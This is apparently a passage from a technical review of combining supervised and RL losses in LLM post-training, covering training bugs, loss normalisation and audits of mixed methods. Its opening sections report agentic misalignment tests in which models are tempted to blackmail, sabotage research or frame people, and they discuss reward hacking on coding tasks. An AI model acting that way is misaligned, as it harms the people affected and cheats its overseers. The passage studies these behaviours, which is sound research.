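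De la Fuente and Conmy (July 2026) give mixed evidence on whether the effects of training persist through later training. They took two versions of Qwen3-32B that Li, Wichers and colleagues had trained to follow a written specification in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). One version had only SFT on example responses, and the other was trained on documents discussing the specification before the SFT. De la Fuente and Conmy then gave both versions further SFT on harmless, unrelated instructions. At the worst point, the SFT-only version had lost 88% of its reduction in agentic misalignment, and the version with documents had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run. The paper tests no RL, but losses this large from harmless SFT suggest that persistence through RL is not guaranteed.

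In *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic tested whether alignment gains persist through RL by training several versions of a small Claude model with different amounts of alignment training, then running RL on each. The versions that started out better aligned remained better aligned than the others. However, the RL environments were chosen to target harmlessness, so the reward supported what the supervised training had taught. In a separate project on automated alignment research, Anthropic notes that it did not test whether its gains survive extensive RL on other tasks.

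### Matching the auxiliary prompts to the RL tasks

Two differences between these experiments could explain much of the disagreement in their results. Supervised behaviour seems to last when the reward favours it or is neutral, and to fade when the reward works against it. It also seems to transfer less when the RL tasks look unlike the supervised data. One way to address this weaker transfer is to draw the auxiliary prompts from the RL task distribution, for instance by writing demonstrations of honest behaviour for the same coding problems, with the same tools and system prompts.

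*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer account of Anthropic's work, partly supports this. It attributes much of Claude 4's agentic misbehaviour to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. Adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to those chats, even though the tools were useless for the task, made scores on agentic tests improve somewhat faster during RL.

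But similarity to the test prompts wasn't enough on its own. Their agentic tests tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22% of the time. SFT on about 30 million tokens of the assistant resisting in very similar scenarios lowered this only to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of chats in which the assistant advised a user on an ethical dilemma lowered it to about 1%, although those prompts were much less like the tests. What the demonstrations contain can matter more than how closely their prompts resemble the tests, much as stating a rule made boxing spread beyond mathematics. Neither result involved a reward that opposed the behaviour.

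Where the reward does oppose the auxiliary supervision, matching the prompts makes the conflict direct. The same prompt now has a demonstration of honesty and a reward for cheating, so the two gradients oppose each other and the outcome depends on λ. Changing the reward avoids this conflict. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), RL that rewarded only task completion left a model completing restricted tasks safely in 25.0% of attempts, down from 72.9% before training. Subtracting reward for violations on the same tasks raised the figure to 91.7%. Rewards can also teach behaviour that generalises. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found gains outside the training domains. However, penalising violations requires detecting them, and developers often use an auxiliary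 loss because they can't.

None of these experiments mixes a supervised safety loss into RL whose reward favours the unsafe behaviour. A direct test would train three models on the same hackable coding tasks. The first would also train on honest demonstrations in chats, the second on the same number of honest demonstrations in coding tasks with the same λ, and the third on no demonstrations, as a baseline. Counting hacks on held-out coding tasks throughout training would show whether the chat demonstrations never reduced hacking, or reduced it at first until the RL reward reversed the effect.

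## Keeping the two data streams separate and correct in code

An auxiliary loss can also fail to change a model's behaviour because of a bug in the training code. A mixed run sends rollouts and expert traces through the same model and optimiser, and bugs in the code that combines them rarely crash the run. They change the effective λ, apply the wrong loss to some tokens or drop one of the gradients, while the training curves still look plausible.

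### One training step

A GPU can hold only a few long texts at once, so the trainer splits each batch into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, and adds these up before the optimiser changes any parameters. This is called gradient accumulation. It also makes it easy to combine two losses, because the second can add its gradient to the same running total:

```
rollouts = generate(policy, rl_prompts, n=8)    # store log-probs while sampling
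rollouts.adv = group_advantages(rollouts.reward)

for rl_batch in minibatches(rollouts):
    aux_batch = next(aux_loader)                # fresh for every optimiser step
    N_rl  = sum(rl_batch.mask)                  # counted over all GPUs
    N_aux = sum(aux_batch.mask)                 # counted over all GPUs
    clear_gradients()

    for m in split(rl_batch):
        ratio = exp(logp(m) - m.sampling_logp)
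        gain  = min(ratio * m.adv, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) * m.adv)
        backward(-sum(m.mask * gain) / N_rl)

    for m in split(aux_batch):
        backward(-lam * sum(m.mask * logp(m)) / N_aux)

    add_gradients_across_gpus()
    optimiser.step()
```

Here `logp` gives the current policy's log-probability for each token, and `lam` is λ. Each mask is 1 for tokens to include in the loss and 0 for the rest. The auxiliary loop uses no sampling probabilities, ratios or advantages. Methods like LUFFY, which put expert traces in the rollout group, need their own rules for all three.

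Most lines in this outline prevent a specific error:

| Rule | What goes wrong without it | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Load the two kinds of data separately | A filter that discards groups with identical rewards also discards expert traces, which all carry the same placeholder reward | The auxiliary loss vanishes on some steps |
| Compute advantages from rollouts only | A placeholder reward of 0 makes an expert trace look like a failure | Expert traces become less likely |
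| Store each rollout token's probability at sampling | Code that recalculates it before every update sets every ratio to 1 | PPO never clips a token |
| Mask prompt tokens | The model also learns to write questions | Responses run on into a new question |
| Mask tool output | The model learns to write the tool's replies | Rollouts contain invented tool results |
| Take one optimiser step for both losses | Adam cancels part of λ when the auxiliary gradient has a step to itself | Changing λ has less effect than expected |

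Masking errors are easy to miss. The code in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* computes log-probabilities for the prompt and response together and applies the mask later, so forgetting the mask produces no error message.

Some methods deliberately train on tool output. Prime Intellect's *Algorithms*, which documents the company's prime-rl training framework, describes the ECHO method. ECHO applies GRPO only to the tokens the policy wrote and adds a supervised loss on tool responses with a weight of 0.1. The framework's other methods mask tool responses entirely by default.

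### Expert text in the RL loss

Expert traces usually lack sampling probabilities, so if they share a batch with rollouts, the code has to fill the sampling-probability field with some value.

One option is to compute the missing log-probabilities with the current policy. Every ratio then starts at 1, as if the policy had written the trace itself. With an advantage of 1, an expert token with probability 0.001 gets an upward push of 0.999, the same as under SFT, until clipping stops it at a probability of 0.0012. Filling the field with zeros instead implies a probability of 1, as LUFFY assumes, and gives the same token a push of 0.001. The choice of default can therefore change the push on unfamiliar tokens a thousandfold.

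The reward field causes a separate problem. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct and an expert trace joins the group with a placeholder reward of 0. The trace's advantage is −0.53, so the update makes the expert solution less likely. Adding the trace also raises the correct rollouts' advantage from +1.73 to +1.87.

Frameworks guard against these errors in different ways. Trinity-RFT's *Algorithm 进阶开发*, a guide to adding algorithms to that framework, shows how to build a mixed loss called MIX. The implementation reads rollouts and expert traces from separate buffers, marks each row as expert or not, and uses the mark to choose the row's loss. Expert rows also get advantages of zero, so one that reaches the RL loss by mistake adds no gradient there, although its tokens still increase the denominator. Prime Intellect's framework checks the configuration before training and rejects it if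 it would send text from a frozen model to the RL loss.

### How a shared denominator changes λ

Dividing both losses by the total number of tokens in the combined batch makes λ depend on text length. With $N_{\text{RL}}$ rollout tokens and $N_{\text{aux}}$ auxiliary tokens, the effective coefficient is

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda\,\frac{N_{\text{aux}}}{N_{\text{RL}}}$$

CHORD's mathematics runs used 256 rollouts and 64 expert traces per step, and the traces averaged 6,132 tokens. If the rollouts average 659 tokens, as the untrained model's responses do, a λ of 0.1 acts like 0.23. If they grow to 1,423 tokens, the average after pure RL, it acts like 0.11, so the weight of the expert data halves with no change in settings. Switching to a dataset with longer traces would raise it.

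Prime Intellect's framework divides each loss by its own token count across all GPUs, so adding tokens to one loss doesn't dilute the other. Fireworks AI's training service instead divides the accumulated gradient by the total number of tokens that contributed to it by default, so a developer who mixes two losses there has to correct for the difference in token count.

Separate counts work best when the auxiliary batch has a fixed size. In HPT, which uses SFT only on prompts where every rollout fails, the number of expert traces varies from step to step. Dividing the loss on those traces by their token count splits the same total weight λ among the failed prompts, whether there is one or thirty. Dividing by a fixed number, such as the number of prompts in the batch, lets the influence of expert data grow with the number of failures. It also avoids dividing by zero when no prompt fails.

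### Reused traces and mismatched templates

PPO often trains for several epochs on the same rollouts. If the code attaches one auxiliary batch of expert traces to the rollouts when it collects them, every epoch repeats those traces too. Clipping limits the repeated updates on the rollouts but not on the traces, so the supervised loss's share of the update grows over the epochs.

If the trainer reuses an auxiliary batch across optimiser steps, the auxiliary loss shows a sawtooth pattern, falling during each set of epochs and jumping when new traces arrive. Drawing a fresh auxiliary batch for every step prevents this but uses up the dataset faster. With 500 traces and 64 per step, the trainer starts repeating traces within eight steps, so the developer should track the loss on held-out traces.

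The prompt format also has to match across the two streams. A chat template turns a conversation into one string by adding markers that show who is speaking and where each turn ends. In the README of OpenRLHF, an RL training framework, the example SFT command puts the plain words "User" and "Assistant" around each question, while the example RL command uses the template that comes with the model's tokeniser. Each command works on its own, but a developer who copied both into one mixed run would teach the expert's behaviour under one format and sample rollouts under the other.

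Both data loaders should produce identical prompt tokens for the same question. If they didn't, the auxiliary loss would fall normally while the rollouts changed little. This looks like the prompt-dependent learning described in the previous section, but it is much easier to fix. The expert response must also end with the policy's end-of-turn marker, or the model may learn to keep writing until it reaches the length limit.

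### The optimiser that received one micro-batch

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports two bugs in widely used software that had weakened SFT. The more damaging one was in DeepSpeed, a library that spreads training over many GPUs. Its ZeRO stages 1 and 2 divide the optimiser's stored values among the GPUs, and an offloading option moves those values to main memory to save GPU memory.

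An offloaded optimiser can use a gradient only after the code has copied it to main memory. DeepSpeed copied only the first micro-batch's gradient, so the later gradients accumulated correctly on the GPU but never reached the optimiser. If a batch of 64 traces was split into eight micro-batches of eight, only the first eight traces affected the update.

Training continued because Adam largely cancels the overall scale of the gradient, so the steps were roughly their usual size. However, they came from an eighth of the data and were noisier. The clearest symptom was a gradient norm far below that of the same run without offloading.

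The bug came from DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload* (September 2024), which corrected a micro-batch counter that started at a different number on the first training step than on later ones. The change also altered the condition for copying gradients so that it excluded every micro-batch after the first. DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm* later fixed the bug by copying the gradient after every micro-batch. According to that fix, someone had already pointed out the problem in a comment on the earlier change.

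The bug affected any framework that used DeepSpeed's ZeRO stage 1 or 2 with an offloaded optimiser, including OpenRLHF, LLaMA-Factory and Hugging Face's TRL. It did not affect verl, an RL framework that doesn't use DeepSpeed. Several mixed methods ran in verl while their SFT baselines ran in the affected frameworks, so the bug distorted published comparisons.

The same bug would have been worse in a mixed loop. If the RL micro-batches came first, as in the outline above, the optimiser would receive the gradient from only one RL micro-batch and none from the auxiliary data, so changing λ would have no effect.

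DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* repaired a related bug with the opposite result. It occurred when the number of accumulation steps was set to 1 but the code computed several gradients before each optimiser step, which is a natural way to code two losses. DeepSpeed kept only the last gradient, so a loop with one RL pass followed by one auxiliary pass would become pure SFT. In the repair's test on a small network, the bug left some parameters 0.002 away from their correct values. This is twice the learning rate, as one would expect if Adam's first step moved a parameter in the wrong direction.

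A third DeepSpeed bug affected ZeRO stage 1 when the model was in 16-bit precision and the accumulated gradient was in 32-bit. According to DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1*, the GPUs averaged their gradients before adding the last micro-batch. Each GPU updates its own portion of the parameters, so for the last micro-batch, each portion learned only from its own GPU's data. In a mixed loop that ends with the auxiliary loss, that data would be expert traces.

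The person who found this bug noticed that changing the number of texts per GPU changed the result, even though the total batch size stayed at 64. Two such runs ended with losses of 6.896 and 6.999 before the fix, and 6.9057 and 6.9059 after it. DeepSpeed 0.19.0 includes all three fixes, and 0.19.2 added a function for training steps that compute several gradients.

### Averages of averages

The second bug that Limozin and colleagues describe is in how the code averages the loss. Suppose one micro-batch has 100 target tokens with an average loss of 1, and another has 900 with an average loss of 2. The correct average per token is

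$$\frac{100 \times 1 + 900 \times 2}{1000} = 1.9$$

but averaging the two micro-batch means gives $(1+2)/2 = 1.5$. The gradient has the same error. Each token in the short micro-batch counts nine times as much as each token in the long one. The same thing happens across GPUs if each computes its own mean before they average their gradients.

The formula is harmless in pretraining, where developers usually pack documents so that every micro-batch has the same number of tokens. SFT code inherited the formula, but expert responses vary in length, so the error affects almost every SFT step.

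The correct calculation needs the total count before the first backward pass. Each GPU adds up its token losses to get a sum $S_k$, and the GPUs add their token counts to get $N$. With $D$ GPUs, each then uses the loss

$$L_k = \frac{D\,S_k}{N}$$

Distributed training normally averages gradients over GPUs, so without the factor $D$ the result would be $D$ times too small. If the two micro-batches above are on different GPUs, their losses are 0.2 and 3.6, which average to 1.9.

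Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) reproduced the problem by splitting a batch of 16 in different ways. Runs with more accumulation steps had higher training loss, and replacing the average with a plain sum made the loss curves match. The paper's proof that the faulty average is always too high assumes that every text has the same total loss regardless of its length. That assumption fails in the example above, where the longer text has a much higher total loss and the faulty average is too low.

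Fixes have arrived at different times:

| Framework | Status |
|---|---|
| Unsloth and Hugging Face's trainers | Fixed in October 2024 |
| verl | Fixed in November 2025 |
| SkyRL | Fixed in March 2026 |
| OpenRLHF | Limozin and colleagues submitted a fix |
| LLaMA-Factory | Unfixed when Limozin and colleagues wrote |

Adding an auxiliary loss can reintroduce the bug. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* explains that a custom loss function has to accept the total token count and divide by it. Otherwise the trainer divides by the number of accumulation steps, and a loss that returns a mean for each micro-batch becomes an average of averages again. A mixed loss needs two counts, one for each kind of data.

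Hugging Face's *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses* later corrected a small error in that count. A language model doesn't predict the first token of a text, but the code could count it as a target. The error doesn't occur when the first token belongs to a masked prompt. With pretraining text, it adds one token per document to the count, or 0.1% for a document of 1,000 tokens.

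In SkyRL, justinvyu (2026) changed the loss function to return a plain sum and moved the division into the advantages. Tinker, a commercial training service, works the same way. This makes it easy to combine losses correctly, but the developer must supply $1/N_{\text{RL}}$ and $\lambda/N_{\text{aux}}$ as weights. If both are missing, the effective λ again depends on text lengths.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of RL training failures, reports a related problem in TRL's GRPO loss, which averaged over the tokens in each micro-batch. It gives the symptom as a non-zero loss at the first update and advises developers to set TRL's `loss_type` explicitly. But a correct average over all tokens also gives a non-zero loss when correct and wrong answers differ in length. Developers can tell whether the code averages over micro-batches only by splitting the same batch in different ways and comparing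 the results.

The DeepSpeed bug lowered scores far more than the loss-averaging bug. Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT in OpenRLHF and averaged its scores on six benchmarks. Fixing only the DeepSpeed bug raised the average from 48.3% to 53.4%, while fixing only the loss averaging raised it to 49.1%. Fixing both raised it to 54.0%, close to the 53.8% from verl. Each figure is the mean of three runs. The gains from fixing the loss averaging are small enough to be chance, but that fix clearly reduced the step-to-step variation in the training loss.

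### Separation within a step

When training InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues kept the two kinds of data separate by computing the PPO gradient and then the pretraining gradient, adding both to the same buffer, and taking one optimiser step. The two batches did not need the same format or size, and the pretraining batch needed no rewards or placeholder probabilities.

The fine-tuning framework ms-swift offers the CHORD method of Zhang and colleagues as an addition to its GRPO trainer. The developer names a separate SFT dataset and sets a separate batch size. The settings use the paper's $\mu$, and a desired λ corresponds to $\mu = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The values below follow the decaying schedule from the paper's mathematics run:

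| Setting | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `chord_sft_dataset` | Source of the expert traces | chosen by the developer |
| `chord_sft_per_device_train_batch_size` | Expert traces per GPU in each mini-batch | depends on the number of GPUs |
| `chord_mu_peak` | Highest μ | 0.9 |
| `chord_mu_valley` | Final μ | 0.05 |
| `chord_mu_warmup_steps` | Steps to reach the peak | 0 |
| `chord_mu_decay_steps` | Steps from the peak to the final value | 200 |

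Trinity-RFT's MIX loss takes rollouts and expert traces in one batch and uses an expert mark to separate them. The example batch has 192 rollouts and 64 expert traces, with μ set to 0.1. The loss also logs metrics for each kind of data under separate names, which makes many of the symptoms above visible.

However, the guide's code requires the developer to enter the RL and expert example counts, 192 and 64, by hand, separately from the setting that controls the share of expert data. Raising that share from a quarter to a half means both counts should be 128. If the developer doesn't update them, the SFT loss doubles and the RL loss falls by a third, so the effective λ triples.

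The code also weights each micro-batch's average by the number of expert traces in it, not the number of tokens. With one trace of 100 tokens and one of 900, as in the earlier example, the loss is 1.9 if both are in the same micro-batch and 1.5 if they are in different ones. The formula at the top of the guide averages within each trace first, which always gives 1.5. Either average is reasonable, but the result shouldn't depend on how the traces are split into micro-batches.

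CORD has to compute both gradients in full before projecting. Yu and colleagues point out that projecting within each micro-batch would usually give a different update.

### Separation in time

Alternating between RL and supervised phases avoids shared batches and denominators. An early example, *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020), trained agents to play video games by alternating between improving the policy with PPO and training the policy's network to predict rewards. During the second phase, a KL penalty kept the policy's behaviour from changing much. A strong KL penalty would work against an SFT phase meant to change behaviour.

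ReLIFT applies the same idea to language models, taking an SFT step whenever it has collected enough problems the model failed to solve. Limozin and colleagues count 138 SFT steps in a ReLIFT run with 500 RL steps. They estimate that these steps use under 2% of the run's compute, since SFT needs no rollouts.

The main coding risk is training on stale rollouts. An SFT step changes the policy, so the rollout generator must load the new weights before it continues. This is harder in systems that generate and train at the same time. In Prime Intellect's framework, generation normally runs one step ahead of training, so after an added SFT step, the next rollouts would come from the policy from before that step. Their stored sampling probabilities would still give correct importance ratios, but more tokens might reach the clipping limit.

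With alternation, each phase's learning rate and how often the phases switch also act like λ, though neither appears in the loss. If a framework uses one learning-rate schedule for the whole run, it may count SFT steps as RL steps, so the learning rate falls sooner than planned.

### Separation in parameters

The most complete separation is to train the SFT and RL models separately and merge them afterwards, as Yuan and colleagues do with DoTS. By default, DoTS keeps the largest 30% of the entries in each model's weight change and rescales them to restore the change's original norm. It then searches for two coefficients, one for each change.

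The search tries different coefficients on a small set of questions, without needing the correct answers. It looks for merged models whose answers agree with one another and whose text has low perplexity, meaning that the models assign it high probability. Either measure can mislead, because a model can be consistently and confidently wrong. But the coefficients found on mathematics questions also worked on general-knowledge benchmarks without retuning.

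Merging two separately trained models avoids all the errors in masks, ratios and denominators that come from mixing data, and the developer can change the balance between the models without retraining. Yuan and colleagues put merging at about 20 GPU-hours, compared with more than 600 for methods that train on both kinds of data. But the 20 hours cover only the search, not training the two models, so the comparison is fair only if both models already exist.

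Merging also loses one of the main benefits of mixing, because during RL the expert traces can't help the policy on problems it never solves.

### Tests before a long run

A few short tests on a small model can catch most of these errors. The tests should compare gradients just before the optimiser step, because Adam can hide an error in the gradient's scale.

With λ = 0, the mixed code should give the same gradient as the plain RL code on the same stored rollouts. A difference means expert traces are affecting the advantages, the denominator or the choice of rollouts. The auxiliary batch should still pass through the model in this test, since code that skips it at λ = 0 would leave the mixing untested. A very small λ should also give nearly the same gradient, except when CORD protects the auxiliary loss, because its correction to the RL gradient doesn't shrink with λ. CORD handles λ = 0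 as a special case, so the test at zero doesn't check its behavior at small values.

With the RL loss turned off and λ = 1, the code should match an ordinary SFT trainer. In ms-swift or Trinity-RFT, setting μ to 1 does this. The comparison tests the chat template, prompt mask and loss average. It is most useful if the SFT trainer comes from a different framework, because two programs built on the same library can share a bug. Limozin and colleagues confirmed the DeepSpeed bug by comparing OpenRLHF with verl.

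Splitting a batch into one, two or eight micro-batches, or changing the number of GPUs, should not change the gradient beyond rounding error. A test of this needs texts of very different lengths, because equal lengths can hide the mistake of averaging the micro-batches' averages. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* includes a short test with one text of 10 target tokens and another of 6. It compares only the losses, so it would not have caught DeepSpeed's main bug, which discarded most of the gradients after computing every loss. Running the auxiliary micro-batches before the RL ones also exposes code that keeps only the first or last gradient.

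Other faults appear only during a full run, so the trainer should log each loss's gradient norm separately. If both losses share a gradient buffer, the trainer can copy the buffer after the RL pass, then subtract that copy from the buffer after the auxiliary pass to get the auxiliary gradient. This takes extra memory, but doing it every 50 steps or so is enough to show whether one gradient has vanished or come to dominate. The number of tokens in each loss, the share of clipped rollout tokens and the average rollout length take little compute, so the trainer can log them at every step.

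The trainer should also regularly sample responses to held-out prompts from both the RL tasks and the auxiliary data. *What Broke & Why* describes a TRL fault in which the software that generated rollouts never received the updated weights after leaving a memory-saving mode. In plain RL, this fault is easy to notice because the reward stays flat, but in a mixed run the auxiliary loss would keep falling because the trainer's copy of the model was still learning from expert traces. The held-out samples must therefore come from the trainer's latest saved weights. Comparing them with fresh rollouts on the same prompts would reveal that the two copies had diverged.

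## Whether mixing beats supervised training followed by RL

A developer with expert traces can also finish SFT first and then run RL without them. This sequential pipeline needs no mixed batches or λ, so mixing is worthwhile only if it gives better results. In an April 2026 audit, a corrected sequential pipeline beat all five mixed methods in the comparison on mathematics. Several 2025 papers had reported that mixing did better, but the audit traced much of that advantage to faulty or poorly tuned SFT runs. Results from other tasks are less one-sided.

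### The case for mixing in 2025

Yan and colleagues reported that LUFFY beat earlier RL-only methods by an average of 6.4 points on six mathematics benchmarks and by 6.2 points on tests in other subjects. Its mathematics gain over their own on-policy RL run was 4.6 points. These comparisons are all with RL alone, so they don't show whether SFT followed by RL would have done as well.

Zhang and colleagues compared CHORD with the sequential pipeline directly. For mathematics they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 5,000 expert traces and 20,000 RL problems. They tried two SFT stages: a light one of a single epoch, and the checkpoint with the best test score from a search over learning rates and epochs. The last column of the table is the function-calling benchmark, for which they trained Llama 3.2 3B with 500 traces. All scores are percentages:

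| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure RL | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 77.1 |
| Light SFT, then RL | 52.5 | 11.9 | 11.6 | 44.6 | 77.2 |
| Best SFT, then RL | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 76.1 |
| CHORD with token weights | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 |

CHORD leads in every column, though by only about a point on the two AIME contests. The baseline is strong, but it may not be the best sequential pipeline, because Zhang and colleagues picked the SFT checkpoint by its score before RL, which is a poor guide to its score afterwards. On function calls, the light checkpoint scored 34.0% before RL and the best one 69.8%, yet after RL the light one was ahead by 1.1 points. Choosing the checkpoint by its score after RL might have narrowed CHORD's lead.

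### The April 2026 audit

Limozin and colleagues compared the sequential pipeline with five mixed methods. All six started from the same base models, trained on the same set of about 46,000 problems with DeepSeek-R1 solutions, and took 500 steps with eight rollouts per prompt. The sequential pipeline ran three epochs of SFT before its 500 RL steps. They trained it three times, with new random seeds for both stages. They reran LUFFY and ReLIFT and took the other scores from the original papers.

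Fixing the two software bugs described in the previous section raised their SFT average from 48.3% to 54.0%. SRFT's baseline was weak for another reason. Fu and colleagues used one-tenth the learning rate of the other papers and twice the batch size. SFT averaged 48.3% with those settings and 53.8% with the usual settings. On the same benchmarks, SRFT's lead over SFT shrinks from 6.2 points in the original paper to 2.1 points.

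The main results are average accuracies in per cent. The mathematics columns cover six benchmarks for Qwen and five for Llama, and the middle column covers three tests of science and general knowledge:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
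| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| LUFFY, as published | 50.1 | 57.8 | none |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |

On mathematics, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by RL scores 3.8 points higher than the best mixed method with Qwen and 22.2 points higher with Llama. Its scores varied by only about 0.3 points across three Qwen runs. With Qwen, SFT alone beats the mixed methods LUFFY and Prefix-RFT and comes within a point of two others, HPT and SRFT.

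The training curves suggest why the gap is so much wider on Llama, which saw little mathematical reasoning in pretraining. After SFT, Llama began RL with a reward of about 60%, so most groups of rollouts could contain a success. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, its reward started near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps. Limozin and colleagues argue that mixed methods have to teach the model mathematics and refine that ability at the same time, while most rollouts provide no training signal.

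They also tried a shorter RL stage, with 50 steps at five times the learning rate, which reached 55.6% on mathematics and 59.2% on the other subjects. They estimate that this run, including SFT, takes $3.6\times10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, compared with $6.7\times10^{19}$ for LUFFY and $8.8\times10^{19}$ for ReLIFT. By the same formula, the 500-step pipeline takes about $14.5\times10^{19}$, more than twice as many as LUFFY. The 55.6% score is therefore the one to compare with LUFFY on compute, since the pipeline reaches 57.0% only with the longer run.

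### What the audit leaves open

Both reruns scored below the published results, LUFFY by 3.8 points and ReLIFT by 2.0 on the five benchmarks that its paper also reports. Each rerun used one seed. The rerun figures are therefore a poor measure of the size of the gap. But both methods still trail on their published scores, which also fall well short of 57.0%, and Zhong and colleagues had also failed to reproduce LUFFY's full score.

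A larger difficulty is that the comparison changes the amount of supervised learning as well as its order relative to RL. The methods share a dataset, but three epochs of SFT process about 138,000 traces, while LUFFY processes 64,000 in its 500 steps. ReLIFT processes about 8,800, at a fiftieth of the learning rate of a separate SFT stage.

HPT's result on Llama suggests that the amount of supervised training matters a great deal. HPT uses SFT on prompts where the policy mostly fails, so when the policy starts out scoring near zero, training begins as almost pure SFT. HPT still finished 12.4 points below SFT alone. Combining RL with SFT in the same stage can't easily explain that gap, since RL had little influence early on. Weaker supervised training is a more likely cause, though HPT's score also comes from a paper that used a simpler chat template for Llama.

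Outside mathematics, SRFT leads the sequential pipeline by 2.6 points. Most of that lead comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, where SRFT scored 46.4% and the sequential pipeline 40.6%. With so few questions, the score from a single run can differ from the model's true accuracy by several points. SFT alone scored 24.6%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. RL brought the score back up, but stopping after SFT looks risky.

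The audit used only mathematics training data and did not retest CHORD, which Limozin and colleagues list among the methods whose SFT baselines may need checking. CHORD's comparison also used different conditions, with a model that already followed instructions and a ninth as many traces. The audit therefore does not overturn CHORD's lead, but the evidence for that lead comes from one team. Limozin and colleagues also grant that a mixed stage might help if it started from a properly trained SFT model. None of the papers they examined had tested this, because those papers presented mixing as a replacement for SFT followed by RL.

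### Supervised training on a much larger scale

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion four months before the audit, without looking for bugs, in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on up to 889,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions and tested it on 2,157 problems. The scores are higher than the audit's because more than half of the test problems are grade-school level.

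With little compute, mixing outperformed SFT. LUFFY, Prefix-RFT and plain RL all reached about 71.5% within $25\times10^{18}$ operations, when SFT was still at 69.8%, but they then levelled off. Curves fitted to the runs put the limit at 72.7% for LUFFY and 74.3% for RL with DAPO's prompt filter. SFT kept improving and peaked at 76.9%, and RL after SFT reached 78.1%.

That SFT run used about 40 times as much compute as the mixed methods needed to level off, and it trained on 889,000 traces while they used 37,000. Ding and colleagues defend the smaller dataset by reporting that LUFFY did slightly worse when it drew from all 889,000 traces. But they stopped those runs after 400 steps of 64 prompts, so LUFFY saw at most 25,600 traces, which is less than one pass through the smaller dataset. Nobody has yet tested mixing with that much expert data.

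A smaller run in the same paper is a fairer comparison. SFT on 1,000 selected solutions reached 74.1%, above LUFFY's estimated limit, with about a tenth of the compute LUFFY used to reach 71.5%. The selected solutions were long and high-quality, so the data still differ, but a shortage of traces alone can't explain the mixed methods' lower scores.

The results for Llama 3.2 3B resemble the audit's for the larger Llama:

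| Training | Best score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| RL alone | 3.0 |
| LUFFY | 8.5 |
| HPT | 12.2 |
| SFT on 1,000 traces | 24.2 |
| SFT on 889,000 traces | 67.7 |
| SFT on 889,000 traces, then RL | 70.4 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from SFT, and RL adds less than three points. The base model also affects how the mixed methods compare with plain RL. HPT and LUFFY learned notably faster than plain RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which most of the mixed-method papers used, but HPT fell below GRPO on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

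Ding and colleagues recommend starting RL once the SFT loss on held-out traces is within 2% of its minimum, but the benefit of waiting is less clear than they suggest. They compare an estimated final limit of 84.0% after long SFT with 80.7% after a tenth as much SFT. Their full results also include a limit of 82.5% after only a twentieth as much. These limits are extrapolations, and differences of a point or two between them may be noise.

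Their tests outside mathematics also cast doubt on the audit's 24.6%. They noticed that models often answered GPQA questions correctly in a form that automatic checking missed, so they had another language model judge the answers. By that measure, SFT raised the GPQA score by about 30 points, to 57.0%. They trained a different Qwen model on far more data, but some of the damage that SFT appeared to do in the audit may have been a formatting problem that RL then fixed.

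### Mixing after an SFT stage

Ding and colleagues also tested the case the audit left open by starting the mixed methods from an SFT model that had nearly stopped improving. None matched the 78.1% from RL with DAPO's filter, and SRFT didn't train stably.

This is weak evidence against mixing, for two reasons. First, the expert traces in the mixed stage came from the 889,000 that the model had already trained on about six times, so it had little left to learn from them. Second, DAPO's filter may explain the difference. LUFFY and SRFT lack the filter, as does plain GRPO, which collapsed from the same starting point in one set of runs.

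Mixing did much better on a task where RL had almost nothing to reinforce. Hou, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, trained Qwen3-4B to learn new facts from documents. One benchmark, BLANK, has 776 documents on subjects absent from the model's prior knowledge. The other, COUNTER, has 252 documents that contradict what the model had learned, for example by giving a familiar video game a different maker and release date. Each question requires one fact, several facts, or an inference such as someone's age in a given year.

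Every version began with SFT on question-and-answer pairs drawn from the documents. The final stage used a second set of questions, and here Hou and colleagues compared four kinds of training. Their own, Golden-GRPO, adds a correct answer to the group of eight rollouts and gives it the plain SFT gradient multiplied by its advantage, with no importance ratio. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

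| Final stage | BLANK, single facts | BLANK, several facts | BLANK, inference | BLANK, average | COUNTER, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More SFT | 27.6 | 5.5 | 9.3 | 14.1 | 19.4 |
| GRPO | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 14.2 |
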